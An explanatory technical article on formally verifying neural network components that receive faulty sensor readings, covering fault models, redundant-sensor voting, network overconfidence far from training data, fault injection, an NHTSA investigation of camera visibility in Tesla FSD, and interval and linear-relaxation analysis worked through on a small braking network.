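# Verifying machine learning components that receive faulty sensor inputs

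## What it means to verify a trained model inside a larger system

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained model behaves. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, then uses a verification tool to try to prove that the model meets the condition for every input in the set. Because a proof also covers the inputs in the set that nobody has tested, the method interests people who build aircraft, cars and industrial plants, where one wrong output can kill someone.

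A trained model inside a larger system may get its inputs from sensors, and a failing sensor can deliver readings unlike anything in the model's training data. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, argued that verification should extend to such inputs. They suggested that this might require combining forward analysis, which computes the outputs that can follow from a set of inputs, with backward analysis, which computes the inputs that can lead to a set of outputs.

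Formal methods, the family of proof techniques that includes neural network verification, have long been used on ordinary software. Aircraft makers use a tool called Astrée to prove that C programs of a few million lines contain no run-time errors, and the certification standard for avionics software, DO-178C, has accepted such proofs since its revision in the 2010s. Trained models fit this practice badly because their behaviour comes from training, which, as Urban and Miné point out, gives guarantees that are probabilistic and tied to the training data.

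The US National Academies' research agenda *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats data as the specification of a learned component. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, such as every pairing of a camera image with a lidar scan, so the specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training points should get a response between theirs. A broken sensor may produce readings that do not lie between any training points, in which case this assumption does not apply.

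### The path of a reading

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide an autonomous system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the physical dynamics. The sensor takes a reading of the system's true state, such as a car's actual speed and distance from an obstacle. The network turns the reading into an estimate of the state, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics turn the old state and the command into a new state, which the sensor then reads. Watson and colleagues model the readings as random because the same state can produce different readings at different moments. In their model, a sensor fault changes only the first of these four steps.

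Most real systems also preprocess the sensor signal before it reaches the network. Software scales the raw signal, filters out noise, and often clips values that exceed some limit. This step matters for verification because it determines which values can reach the network.

A network's accuracy can depend heavily on its sensor input even when every part of the system works. Watson and colleagues tested TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps guide aircraft along taxiways from images. It estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of a set of bright images and on 53.87% of a set of dark ones.

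Each command changes the state that the sensor observes next, so the system forms a closed loop. Most verification research studies the network alone, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition for tools that verify the whole loop. One of its benchmarks is a cruise controller, a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. The network takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and a tool has to prove that the distance stays above a safe minimum for the next five seconds. The benchmark doesn't include a sensor. The network receives the true state, sampled every tenth of a second, so a proof assumes perfect readings.

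### The network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers, wherever it sits in the loop. Most of this literature is about ReLU networks, in which each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max{0, x}, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that the network's outputs can be negative.

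A ReLU neuron has two modes, inactive when its weighted sum is zero or less and active when the sum is positive. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant. The input space is therefore divided into regions, with one such formula in each. Verification is difficult because there can be many regions, and each additional neuron can double the number of mode combinations that a tool may have to consider. In the worst case the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all instances quickly.

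The same structure determines what happens far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on how networks generalise, describes the outermost regions as unbounded. No data lie out there to create further boundaries, so the last formula continues without end, which the paper calls asymptotic extension. An out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data, goes through the same arithmetic as a familiar one and produces an ordinary-looking number, with nothing in the calculation to mark the input as unusual.

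A small invented example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A vehicle has an automatic braking system with two inputs, a distance reading d and a speed reading v, and preprocessing scales both to lie between 0 and 1. A distance of 0 means that the obstacle is at the bumper, and 1 is the longest distance that the interface can deliver. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(v − d + 0.2)
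- h₂ = ReLU(v + d − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The system brakes when y is above 0. The first neuron responds to high speed at short distance and raises y, while the second responds to high speed at long distance and lowers it. Here the network drives the brakes directly, with no separate estimate of the state, and the controller only compares y with 0. The designers planned for one situation, a near obstacle at moderate speed. Their expected input set is all readings with d in [0, 0.4] and v in [0.3, 0.6], and they require the system to brake for every reading in that set.

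### What a proof establishes

A specification requires the output f(x) to satisfy a condition P for every input x in a set X. Computer scientists call the restriction of inputs to X the precondition and the condition P the postcondition. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of an autonomous system near an obstacle. The precondition describes how close the system is to the obstacle, and the postcondition identifies the action it must avoid to prevent a collision. In the braking example, the specification requires y to be greater than 0 for all d in [0, 0.4] and all v in [0.3, 0.6].

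Tools usually check such a statement by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. If they can show that none exists, the specification holds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software, credits this technique with using a certificate instead of a test score to settle whether any input within a declared set can change a component's output. The certificate covers only the declared set X, which somebody has to choose.

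An analysis is sound if every property it marks as proved is true. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement for all formal methods, but they note that many tools are sound only for an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results.

Scoring in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers shows how much the field cares about soundness. In 2025, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong result lost 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer correctly describes that verdict as high-confidence but unsound, because a violation could lie between the samples.

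Exact answers often take too much computation, so a sound tool works with simpler sets that err in a known direction. An over-approximation is guaranteed to contain the true set. Suppose a quantity can only be 1, 3 or 5, and a tool records it as the interval from 1 to 5. The interval is easy to store and calculate with, and it includes every possible value. But it also contains 4, so the tool cannot prove that the quantity never equals 4, although that is true, and it raises a false alarm. A tool that can raise false alarms is incomplete. A complete tool answers every question it accepts, given enough time.

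An under-approximation lies entirely inside the true set. In the braking example, an under-approximation of the inputs that trigger the brakes would contain only readings at which the system definitely brakes, but would leave out some others at which it also brakes. To prove that no dangerous output can occur, a tool needs an over-approximation of the possible outputs, because any output it missed could be dangerous. If the tool is instead listing readings that an engineer can safely rely on, it needs an under-approximation of the safe set. Using the wrong kind makes the argument unsound, even when the arithmetic shows no error.

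### Expected inputs and possible inputs

The expected input set contains the inputs that the designers anticipated. The hardware and software determine the sensor range, which contains every value that the sensor interface can physically deliver, plausible or not. In the braking example, the sensor range is the full square where d and v each range from 0 to 1, and the expected set is a small rectangle inside it.

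Suppose an obstacle is close ahead, at a true distance of 0.2, and the distance sensor fails and delivers 1. The danger depends on the true distance, but the network receives only the reading. Because 1 is outside the expected set, the specification places no requirement on y, and even a valid proof of the specification gives no reason to expect that the brakes will come on. A fault can also produce a false reading inside the expected set, such as 0.35 instead of 0.2. The proof still applies in that case, because it concerns the numbers the network receives, whether or not they are accurate.

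Enlarging the input set X to the whole sensor range is easy, but specifying the outputs is harder. The system should not brake at every reading in that range, and somebody must say what it should do at readings that make no physical sense.

### What existing proofs cover, and what Urban and Miné asked for

Most of the work that Urban and Miné reviewed verified only small neighbourhoods of known inputs, which cover far less than the full sensor range. The property it verified is local robustness. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) defines this property for a satellite application as the requirement that a model assign every slightly perturbed version of an input to the same class as the input itself. The neighbourhood is usually a box around a data point x, containing every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. Exceptions in the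 review include proofs that cover wide ranges of speeds and courses for ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, judged three years later that nearly all existing work still followed this pattern, which they call "data as specification". For one head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, they took the region of inputs that belong to the advisory "weak left" and drew the largest verifiable boxes around three reference points. The boxes covered only 4.23% of the region. More reference points would cover more, but they would still have to come from existing data.

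The properties used in 2025 are more mixed. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark from Collins Aerospace in which a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor measurements over time. Some of its properties are local and let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around a test point. Others are "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges. The second kind comes much closer to covering a faulty sensor because the inputs need not be near any recorded data point, although an engineer still chose the ranges.

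In the closing pages of the review, Urban and Miné proposed a research direction for deployed models: verification methods should cover a model's behaviour "under all circumstances and not just over the expected safe input space". They reasoned that a model inside a larger machine-learning-based system is more exposed to unexpected inputs, such as those caused by malfunctioning sensors. They expected that handling these inputs would probably require more sophisticated methods, "possibly combining forward and backward analyses", and progress on scalability. The passage is a few sentences long and heavily hedged. It contains no algorithm for faulty sensors and no experiment with them, and it leaves open whether verification could literally cover all circumstances.

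One precedent is Libra, a tool that Urban and others built to check whether sensitive attributes such as race or sex can alter a network's decision. Libra runs a fast forward analysis to sort the input space into groups and a slower backward analysis to find the inputs where bias occurs. Its running time depended more on the size of the input set than on the size of the network. Urban and Miné report that it could take a few days to analyze the full input space of a network with 20 hidden neurons, but only about three hours for a fraction of the input space of a network with 1,280.

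This is a difficulty for their proposal, which requires a larger input set. Progress on large networks does not necessarily help. The biggest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million parameters, but the properties that Kaulen and colleagues list for it concern altered pixels in individual images, in some cases a single pixel.

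## What faulty sensors deliver and how trained models respond

A proof that covers faulty sensors must start from a fault model. The model lists the ways a sensor can fail and, for each one, the set of readings the component may receive when the true state is x.

### Faults as sets of readings

Let x be a measured quantity, such as a distance. A perfect sensor delivers x, while a healthy real sensor delivers a value in [x − e, x + e], where e is its permitted error. The table below describes seven common faults and applies each to the distance sensor of the braking example, at a true distance of 0.2 and a true speed of 0.5. The system brakes when the output y is above 0.

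| Fault | Readings for a true value x | Distance reading in the example | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stuck at c | c | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bias b | x + b | 0.7 (b = 0.5) | −0.2 |
| Drift at rate r | x + rt after t seconds | 0.5 (r = 0.01, t = 30) | 0.2 |
| Wrong gain g | gx | 0.4 (g = 2) | 0.3 |
| Noise burst of size n | anything from x − n to x + n | 0 to 0.4 (n = 0.2) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
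| Stale value | the true value some time ago | 0.65 | −0.1 |
| Missing value replaced by zero | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

With these numbers, the stuck sensor, the bias and the stale value each prevent the system from braking in front of a real obstacle. The drift would do the same ten seconds later, when the reading reaches 0.6 and y falls to 0.

Whether zero is a safe replacement for a missing reading depends on what zero means for that input. The replacement in the last row looks harmless because a distance of zero means that the obstacle is at the bumper, but on an empty road it would trigger the brakes for no reason. If the speed reading goes missing instead and the software replaces it with zero, the network receives d = 0.2 and v = 0. Both neurons then output 0, so y is 0 and the brakes stay off.

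Engineers rarely know the exact bias or stuck value in advance, so a practical fault model uses bounds. If the bias is at most 0.5 in either direction, the reading for a true distance x lies in the interval [x − 0.5, x + 0.5]. For a true distance of 0.2, the software clips this interval to the sensor range, which leaves [0, 0.7]. If the sensor can stick at any value, the set of possible readings is the whole sensor range, which includes the readings from every other fault in the table.

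A proof over the whole sensor range would therefore cover any fault of that sensor at a single moment. But with such faults, no network could meet a requirement to brake for every near obstacle and not to brake on a clear road. The network receives d = 1, v = 0.5 both when the road is clear and when the sensor has stuck at 1 in front of an obstacle. Because the network is a fixed function, it must give the same output in both cases. The engineer needs either a narrower fault model or another source of information about the distance.

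The fault model also has to include how many sensors can fail together. With ten sensors, there are 10 ways for exactly one to fail, 55 ways for one or two, and 1,023 ways for one or more. Each of these cases has its own set of possible readings. These sets describe a single moment, so they leave out how a fault behaves over time. A bias of up to 0.1 and a noise burst of up to 0.1 allow the same readings at any moment, but a constant bias shifts every reading in the same direction, while noise can partly cancel out over successive readings.

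### Cameras and lidar

A camera reading is an image, which reaches the network as a long list of pixel brightnesses. If each brightness lies between 0 and 1, the common faults look like this:

- A dead pixel delivers a fixed value, usually 0, whatever light falls on it.
- Dirt on the lens covers a patch of neighbouring pixels. If the dirt has brightness s and opacity a, a pixel whose true value is x delivers (1 − a)x + as.
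- Glare adds an amount of light g, and the pixel delivers x + g or 1, whichever is smaller.

An engineer who knows how many pixels are dead, but not which ones, must consider every choice of positions. In an image of a million pixels, there are a million ways to place one dead pixel and about 500 billion ways to place two. Knowing the positions leaves only one possible image for each scene. Dirt and glare change many more pixels at once, but a few numbers, such as the position, size and opacity of a patch, can describe a simple case. Glare also saturates pixels, which then read 1 regardless of the scene, so no later processing can recover what was there.

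Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses that reflect off objects, and it outputs a list of points. Some pulses never come back, for instance because fog scatters them or a dark surface absorbs them. The reading can then be any subset of the true points. An object that normally returns 20 points has 2²⁰ possible readings, or slightly more than a million. A pulse sent into open sky doesn't come back either, so software that treats a missing return as empty space can report a clear road when the sensor has failed.

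### Why readings within range can still be unfamiliar

Many faulty readings would pass a simple range check but are unusual in combination with the other inputs. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, and in the training data each covers the full range from 0 to 1 but their readings never differ by more than 0.02. Pairs that agree this closely fill about 4% of the square of possible pairs, so the other 96% are unlike any training example even though both values are in range. With three sensors that agree equally well, the readings that resemble the training data fill about 0.1% of the cube of possible combinations.

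Training does little to determine what a network does in the rest of that space. Suppose a network estimates distance as w₁a + w₂b from two sensor readings a and b. If both readings always equal the true distance in training, every pair of weights that adds to 1 fits the data perfectly, including 0.5 and 0.5 or 3 and −2. If the true distance is then 0.2 and the second sensor is stuck at 1, the first pair gives an estimate of 0.6 and the second gives −1.4. Small disagreements between real sensors, along with the usual methods for keeping weights small, push training towards the first pair. But in the braking example, an estimate of 0.6 is still enough to keep the brakes off at a speed of 0.5.

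Correlations over time can break as well. The cruise controller in the closed-loop competition takes the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed as inputs. If the distance sensor sticks at 50 metres while the relative speed input shows the gap closing at 5 metres per second, each value is normal, but the distance should be falling. This contradiction appears only across successive inputs, and the controller receives one moment at a time.

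### Preprocessing and sensor fusion

The software between the sensor and the network can considerably change how a fault appears in the network's input. Many systems standardise an input by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, a temperature sensor in a plant might have a training mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the software replaces a missing value with 0 before standardising, the network receives (0 − 20)/0.5 = −40, which is 40 standard deviations below the mean. If it replaces the value after standardising, the network receives 0, which is the same input as a real reading of 20 degrees.

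Clipping limits the values that a proof has to cover, but it also removes evidence of a fault, since raw values of 5 and 500 both arrive as 1. Other preprocessing steps spread a fault to healthy inputs. Some image software divides every pixel by the brightest one. If the brightest real pixel is 0.5, a single pixel stuck at 1 halves every other input to the network. An engineer who verifies the network alone therefore has to first work out how preprocessing changes each set of faulty readings.

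Sensor fusion combines information from several sensors into one estimate. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give a driving example in which one module detects obstacles in lidar data, another detects them in camera images, and a fusion algorithm combines the two lists. An out-of-distribution input can make either detector miss an obstacle. The fusion algorithm can also leave an obstacle out of the combined list by matching the wrong detections. Antonante and colleagues count a wrong prediction on an out-of-distribution input as a fault even when the network runs as programmed and the hardware works.

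The simplest way to fuse sensor readings is to average them, but one faulty sensor can shift the average a long way. If two healthy distance sensors read 0.2 and a third is stuck at 1, the average is about 0.47.

### Voting between redundant sensors

A system with three sensors for the same quantity can use the median, the middle of the three readings, instead. Call the two healthy readings a and b, with a no larger than b, and let the faulty reading f be anything at all. There are three cases:

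- If f is below a, the order is f, a, b, and the median is a.
- If f lies between a and b, the median is f.
- If f is above b, the order is a, b, f, and the median is b.

When one of three sensors is faulty, the median reading lies between the two healthy ones, whatever the fault. If both healthy readings are within e of the true distance x, so is the median. This helps verification because a voter that outputs the median narrows the possible inputs for x from the whole sensor range to [x − e, x + e]. With e = 0.05 and obstacles at distances up to 0.4, a proof about the braking network would need to cover distance readings up to 0.45 instead of 1.

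The guarantee no longer holds when two sensors fail. If the healthy sensor reads 0.2 and the faulty ones read 0.9 and 1, the median is 0.9, and the braking system does nothing at a speed of 0.5. If one faulty sensor instead sticks at 0 and the other at 1, the median is still 0.2, but only because they failed in opposite directions. In general, the median of 2k + 1 sensors stays within the range of the healthy readings as long as no more than k are faulty.

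A voter can also work with intervals. Each of n sensors reports an interval that should contain the true value, and the voter keeps the values that lie in at least n − f of these intervals, where f is now the largest number of faulty sensors it has to tolerate. At least n − f sensors are healthy, and their intervals all contain the true value, so the voter never discards it. If two healthy sensors report [0.18, 0.22] and [0.19, 0.23] and a faulty one reports [0.90, 0.94], the voter keeps only the values from 0.19 to 0.22.

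All of these arguments assume a limit on how many sensors are faulty at once. Sensors of the same type in the same place can easily exceed that limit, as when three cameras behind one windscreen face the same low sun. Voting also requires the sensors to measure the same quantity. A camera image and a lidar scan have no median, so vehicles with both need the more complicated kind of fusion.

### Confidence far from the training data

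If a network became less certain whenever its input was strange, the system could ignore the output or ask a human to take over. A classifier does produce a measure of certainty. It gives each class k a score fₖ, and the softmax formula turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. The confidence in class k is exp(fₖ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this measure fails for ReLU classifiers. For almost any input x, the classifier's confidence in one of the classes approaches 1 as x is multiplied by a growing number α. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a linear region, and they consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this.

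The proof uses the division of the input space into regions with one linear formula each. The points αx form a straight ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so the ray can't return to a region it has left. The number of regions is finite, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each class score grows or falls at a constant rate as α increases, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens without limit. Softmax uses exponentials of the scores, so the confidence approaches 100% as the gap widens. With two classes and a gap equal to α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

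Multiplying every input by α is the wrong-gain fault from the table, without an upper limit. Real sensors have limits, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixels stay between 0 and 1. So they tested the effect on networks trained on four image collections. Using images of random noise, they looked for the smallest α at which each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs. They then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, as a preprocessing step would. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still produced a confidence above 95%.

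The networks were less confident on unamplified noise. The digit network's average confidence fell from 99.1% on real test images to 46.3% on smoothed noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, dropped only from 94.9% to 82.5%. But when Hein and colleagues changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to find the highest confidence, the average reached 100% for all four networks, to the precision they report. This result matters more for verification than the averages on unaltered noise, because verification has to cover every input in a set.

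They also tried to fix the problem in training by adding noise images, including the worst variants they could find, and penalising high confidence on them. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell to 10%, the same as a uniform guess among ten classes. Its error on real images changed little, from 8.87% to 8.44%. But amplified noise could still produce 99.9% confidence, at a median α of 45.3, and average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a different collection, stayed at 76.4%. Training against one kind of unfamiliar input did not protect the network against another here. This is a reason to doubt that training on simulated dead pixels would protect a network against other faults, such as glare.

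Later experiments, reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), showed instead that networks with many inputs tend to produce nearly the same prediction for all very unusual inputs. This prediction is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a network trained with squared error to estimate distance, that constant is the average distance in the training data. If the average is 40 metres and the camera is badly blinded, the network would tend to estimate about 40 metres whatever was in front of the car.

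*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the two findings by identifying when each holds. Normalisation layers stop the signals inside a network from growing without limit, and when there are many inputs, a sufficiently distant one can make the network output little more than its built-in constants. Without these effects, the network continues to follow its last linear formula. According to the paper, the constant output is more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling value raises less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

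This seems right for driving, where an estimate of 40 metres looks ordinary and one of 4,000 metres might trigger a check. The two-input braking network shows the other pattern. If nothing clipped its inputs, a distance reading of 5 at a speed of 0.5 would give y = −4.5, so more absurd readings would move the system further from braking. Neither finding gives an engineer an output limit that a proof could use, because both describe tendencies that allow exceptions.

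### Testing with injected faults

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting simulated or recorded sensor data and measuring how the system responds. Hein and colleagues did a simple version of this when they fed noise into working classifiers.

Antonante and colleagues tested a whole driving system by recreating several realistic perception failures in the LGSVL driving simulator, with Baidu's Apollo Auto software driving the car. They added software that checks the outputs of the perception modules and identifies which parts have failed. It detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios, and it typically ran in less than five milliseconds. The result suggests that some perception failures can be detected from the modules' outputs, though it applies only to the failures the researchers chose to recreate.

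Choosing what to inject is difficult. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow a method from ordinary software testing, where engineers list classes of defect, such as a value stuck at one, and then search for inputs that expose them. For a trained model, they first measure some quality of the test data, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting it contains. They add data where the result falls short of a target, then check whether the model performs worse on the enlarged set, which would mean the new data have exposed a weakness. They applied the process to a network that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks in images, and the measured performance of both fell.

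Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that the method leaves many inputs untested, however carefully engineers choose the tests, and that nothing guarantees how the component will behave on the untested ones. They suggest filtering these inputs during operation.

Random testing can bound the failure rate on untested inputs, but only on average. If a tester draws n faults at random and sees no failure, the probability of failure is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.1% after 3,000 runs without a failure. This bound applies only to faults drawn the same way. If real dirt forms patches that the simulator never produces, the bound does not cover them, and even within the simulator a rare combination could still cause a failure.

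### A field case: cameras in poor visibility

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, behaves when its cameras don't have a clear view. FSD is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to detect the road and the vehicles on it, and the driver has to stay ready to take over. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and introduced software meant to detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' performance.

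NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

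In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

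Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* treated the investigation as still open in October 2026, and NHTSA has so far described the defect only as alleged. The crash count includes only failures, so it can't show how often the system handles glare or fog correctly.

Glare differs from the faults in the table because a camera that faces the sun may have nothing wrong with it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as glare or airborne dust, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers can remove need not count. A fault model for a camera has to include such conditions even though no part has broken and a hardware inspection would not reveal them.

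In the letter, NHTSA also asks for much of the information needed to write this fault model, including the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Suppose the cameras could detect a car at up to 150 metres in clear air and 40 metres in fog. The fault model would then have to include an empty road among the possible readings for a car 60 metres ahead in fog.

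## Forward analysis, from sensor readings to possible outputs

When a fault model defines the readings a broken sensor can deliver, forward analysis may show that the system brakes at all of them or at none of them. It may also be inconclusive.

### Interval propagation

The fastest method runs the network once with intervals in place of numbers. To add two intervals, a tool adds their lower ends and their upper ends. A positive weight scales both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. ReLU never decreases, so the tool can apply it to each end separately. The method produces an over-approximation and takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. Urban and Miné place it within abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation that Cousot and Cousot introduced for ordinary programs in the late 1970s.

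In the braking example, the designers expect d in [0, 0.4] and v in [0.3, 0.6]. The calculation goes as follows:

- v − d + 0.2 is smallest at v = 0.3, d = 0.4 and largest at v = 0.6, d = 0, so it lies in [0.1, 0.8], and so does h₁.
- v + d − 1 lies in [−0.7, 0], so h₂ is 0.
- y = h₁ − h₂ lies in [0.1, 0.8].

Every value in the last interval is above 0, which proves that the system brakes at every expected reading.

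Suppose the distance sensor sticks at 1 and the speed stays in [0.3, 0.6]. The sum v − d + 0.2 becomes v − 0.8, which is negative at all these speeds, so h₁ is 0. The sum v + d − 1 becomes v, so h₂ lies in [0.3, 0.6] and y lies in [−0.6, −0.3]. This proves that the brakes stay off at every speed in the range. A single test run could find the failure but couldn't show that it happens at all these speeds.

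If the engineer knows only that the distance reading is in [0, 1], h₁ lies in [0, 0.8], h₂ lies in [0, 0.6], and y lies in [−0.6, 0.8]. These bounds don't determine whether the brakes trigger, because the input set includes both readings that trigger them and readings that don't. A more precise method would not narrow the range of y, since the network produces both extremes when v = 0.6, with y = 0.8 at d = 0 and y = −0.6 at d = 1. Backward analysis can separate the two kinds of readings.

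### Turning faults into input sets

Most of the sensor faults described earlier can be represented as a range of values for one input. The table assumes that the true distance to an obstacle is between 0 and 0.4, the true speed is between 0.3 and 0.6, and readings are clipped to the sensor range.

| Fault | Range of d | Range of v | Interval bounds on y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance stuck at 1 | 1 | [0.3, 0.6] | [−0.6, −0.3] | Never brakes |
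| Distance stuck at an unknown value | [0, 1] | [0.3, 0.6] | [−0.6, 0.8] | None |
| Bias or noise of at most 0.05 | [0, 0.45] | [0.3, 0.6] | [0, 0.8] | None |
| Upward drift of 0.01 per second for up to 30 seconds | [0, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.6] | [−0.3, 0.8] | None |
| Gain between 0.5 and 2 | [0, 0.8] | [0.3, 0.6] | [−0.4, 0.8] | None |
| Stale distance, too long by up to 0.2 | [0, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.6] | [−0.2, 0.8] | None |
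| Missing distance replaced by 0 | 0 | [0.3, 0.6] | [0.5, 0.8] | Always brakes |
| Missing speed replaced by 0 | [0, 0.4] | 0 | [0, 0.2] | None |

The proof failure in the row for a small bias is a false alarm. The lowest output the network can produce there is 0.05, so the system always brakes, but the proof fails because the computed lower bound is 0.

Separate ranges also ignore connections between readings. Suppose a network receives two distance readings that share a bias of up to 0.1 in either direction. Separate ranges allow the errors in the two readings to differ by up to 0.2, although a shared bias shifts both readings equally. An engineer can keep the connection by making the bias b an input and adding a layer in front of the network that adds b to both readings. The enlarged network is still a ReLU network, so the same tools can analyse it. This method also works for networks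 that read a sensor's recent history. If a network takes the last 40 values, a constant bias or a steady drift adds one unknown number, while independent noise adds 40.

When several sensors may drop out, a tool can check each combination of missing inputs separately, or cover them all at once by stretching every range to include the replacement value. For the braking system, this gives d in [0, 0.4] and v in [0, 0.6]. The stretched set includes speeds such as 0.1, which neither a healthy sensor nor a missing value would produce here, so a proof over it is sound but harder to get.

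### The dependency problem

Over the whole sensor range, with d and v both in [0, 1], h₁ lies in [0, 1.2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. These intervals give y in [−1, 1.2], while the true range is [−0.8, 1.2]. The bound of −1 combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, but h₂ reaches 1 only at d = v = 1, where h₁ is 0.2. When the tool replaces each neuron with an interval, it loses the information that both neurons depend on the same two readings.

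Researchers call this the dependency problem. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) illustrates it with subtraction, where an interval [l, u] minus itself gives [l − u, u − l] instead of zero. These overly wide intervals can easily prevent a proof. In an example from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), a steering angle must not exceed 20, but plain intervals allow values up to 22.

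Symbolic intervals narrow the computed output range by giving each neuron a linear formula in the network's inputs. The tool inserts numbers only when it needs a bound, so terms can cancel first. For a small network in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), this narrows the range from [−5, 7] to [−1, 3].

A formula passes through a ReLU unchanged if the neuron is certainly active, and becomes 0 if the neuron is certainly inactive. But if the weighted sum can be positive or negative, the neuron is undecided and no single linear formula describes its output.

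### Linear relaxation

For an undecided neuron, a tool can enclose the ReLU in a triangle. Let z be the weighted sum, with a lower bound l below 0 and an upper bound u above 0. The neuron's output h then satisfies three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower bounds are the two straight pieces of the ReLU graph, and the upper bound is the line that joins the graph's ends at z = l and z = u. Together they form a triangle that contains every true pair of z and h, so the method is sound. The triangle also contains pairs the ReLU cannot produce. For example, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to −lu/(u − l).

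This is precise enough to remove the false alarm for a bias of at most 0.05. In that case h₁ is always active and equals v − d + 0.2. The sum for h₂ lies in [−0.7, 0.05], so the triangle gives h₂ ≤ (v + d − 0.3)/15. Subtracting this from h₁ gives y ≥ (14v − 16d + 3.3)/15. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.02, at v = 0.3 and d = 0.45, so the system always brakes. A median voter over three distance sensors, each with a permitted error of 0.05, produces the same range of readings, so this proof also covers an arbitrary fault in any one of the three.

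A linear-programming solver can use all three inequalities at once, but it becomes slow on large networks. Faster tools use a single lower line h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1, and work out one formula for the whole network. The choice of slope affects how tight the bound on y is. Over the whole sensor range, α = 0 for the first neuron gives y ≥ −1, α = 0.5 gives y ≥ −0.9, and α = 1 gives y ≥ −1.3. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

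### Exact encodings

Exact methods keep both modes of every undecided neuron. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical choices with arithmetic. The tool requires each neuron to satisfy either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z. It also requires that the input belongs to the input set and that the output violates the desired condition, so any solution is a counterexample.

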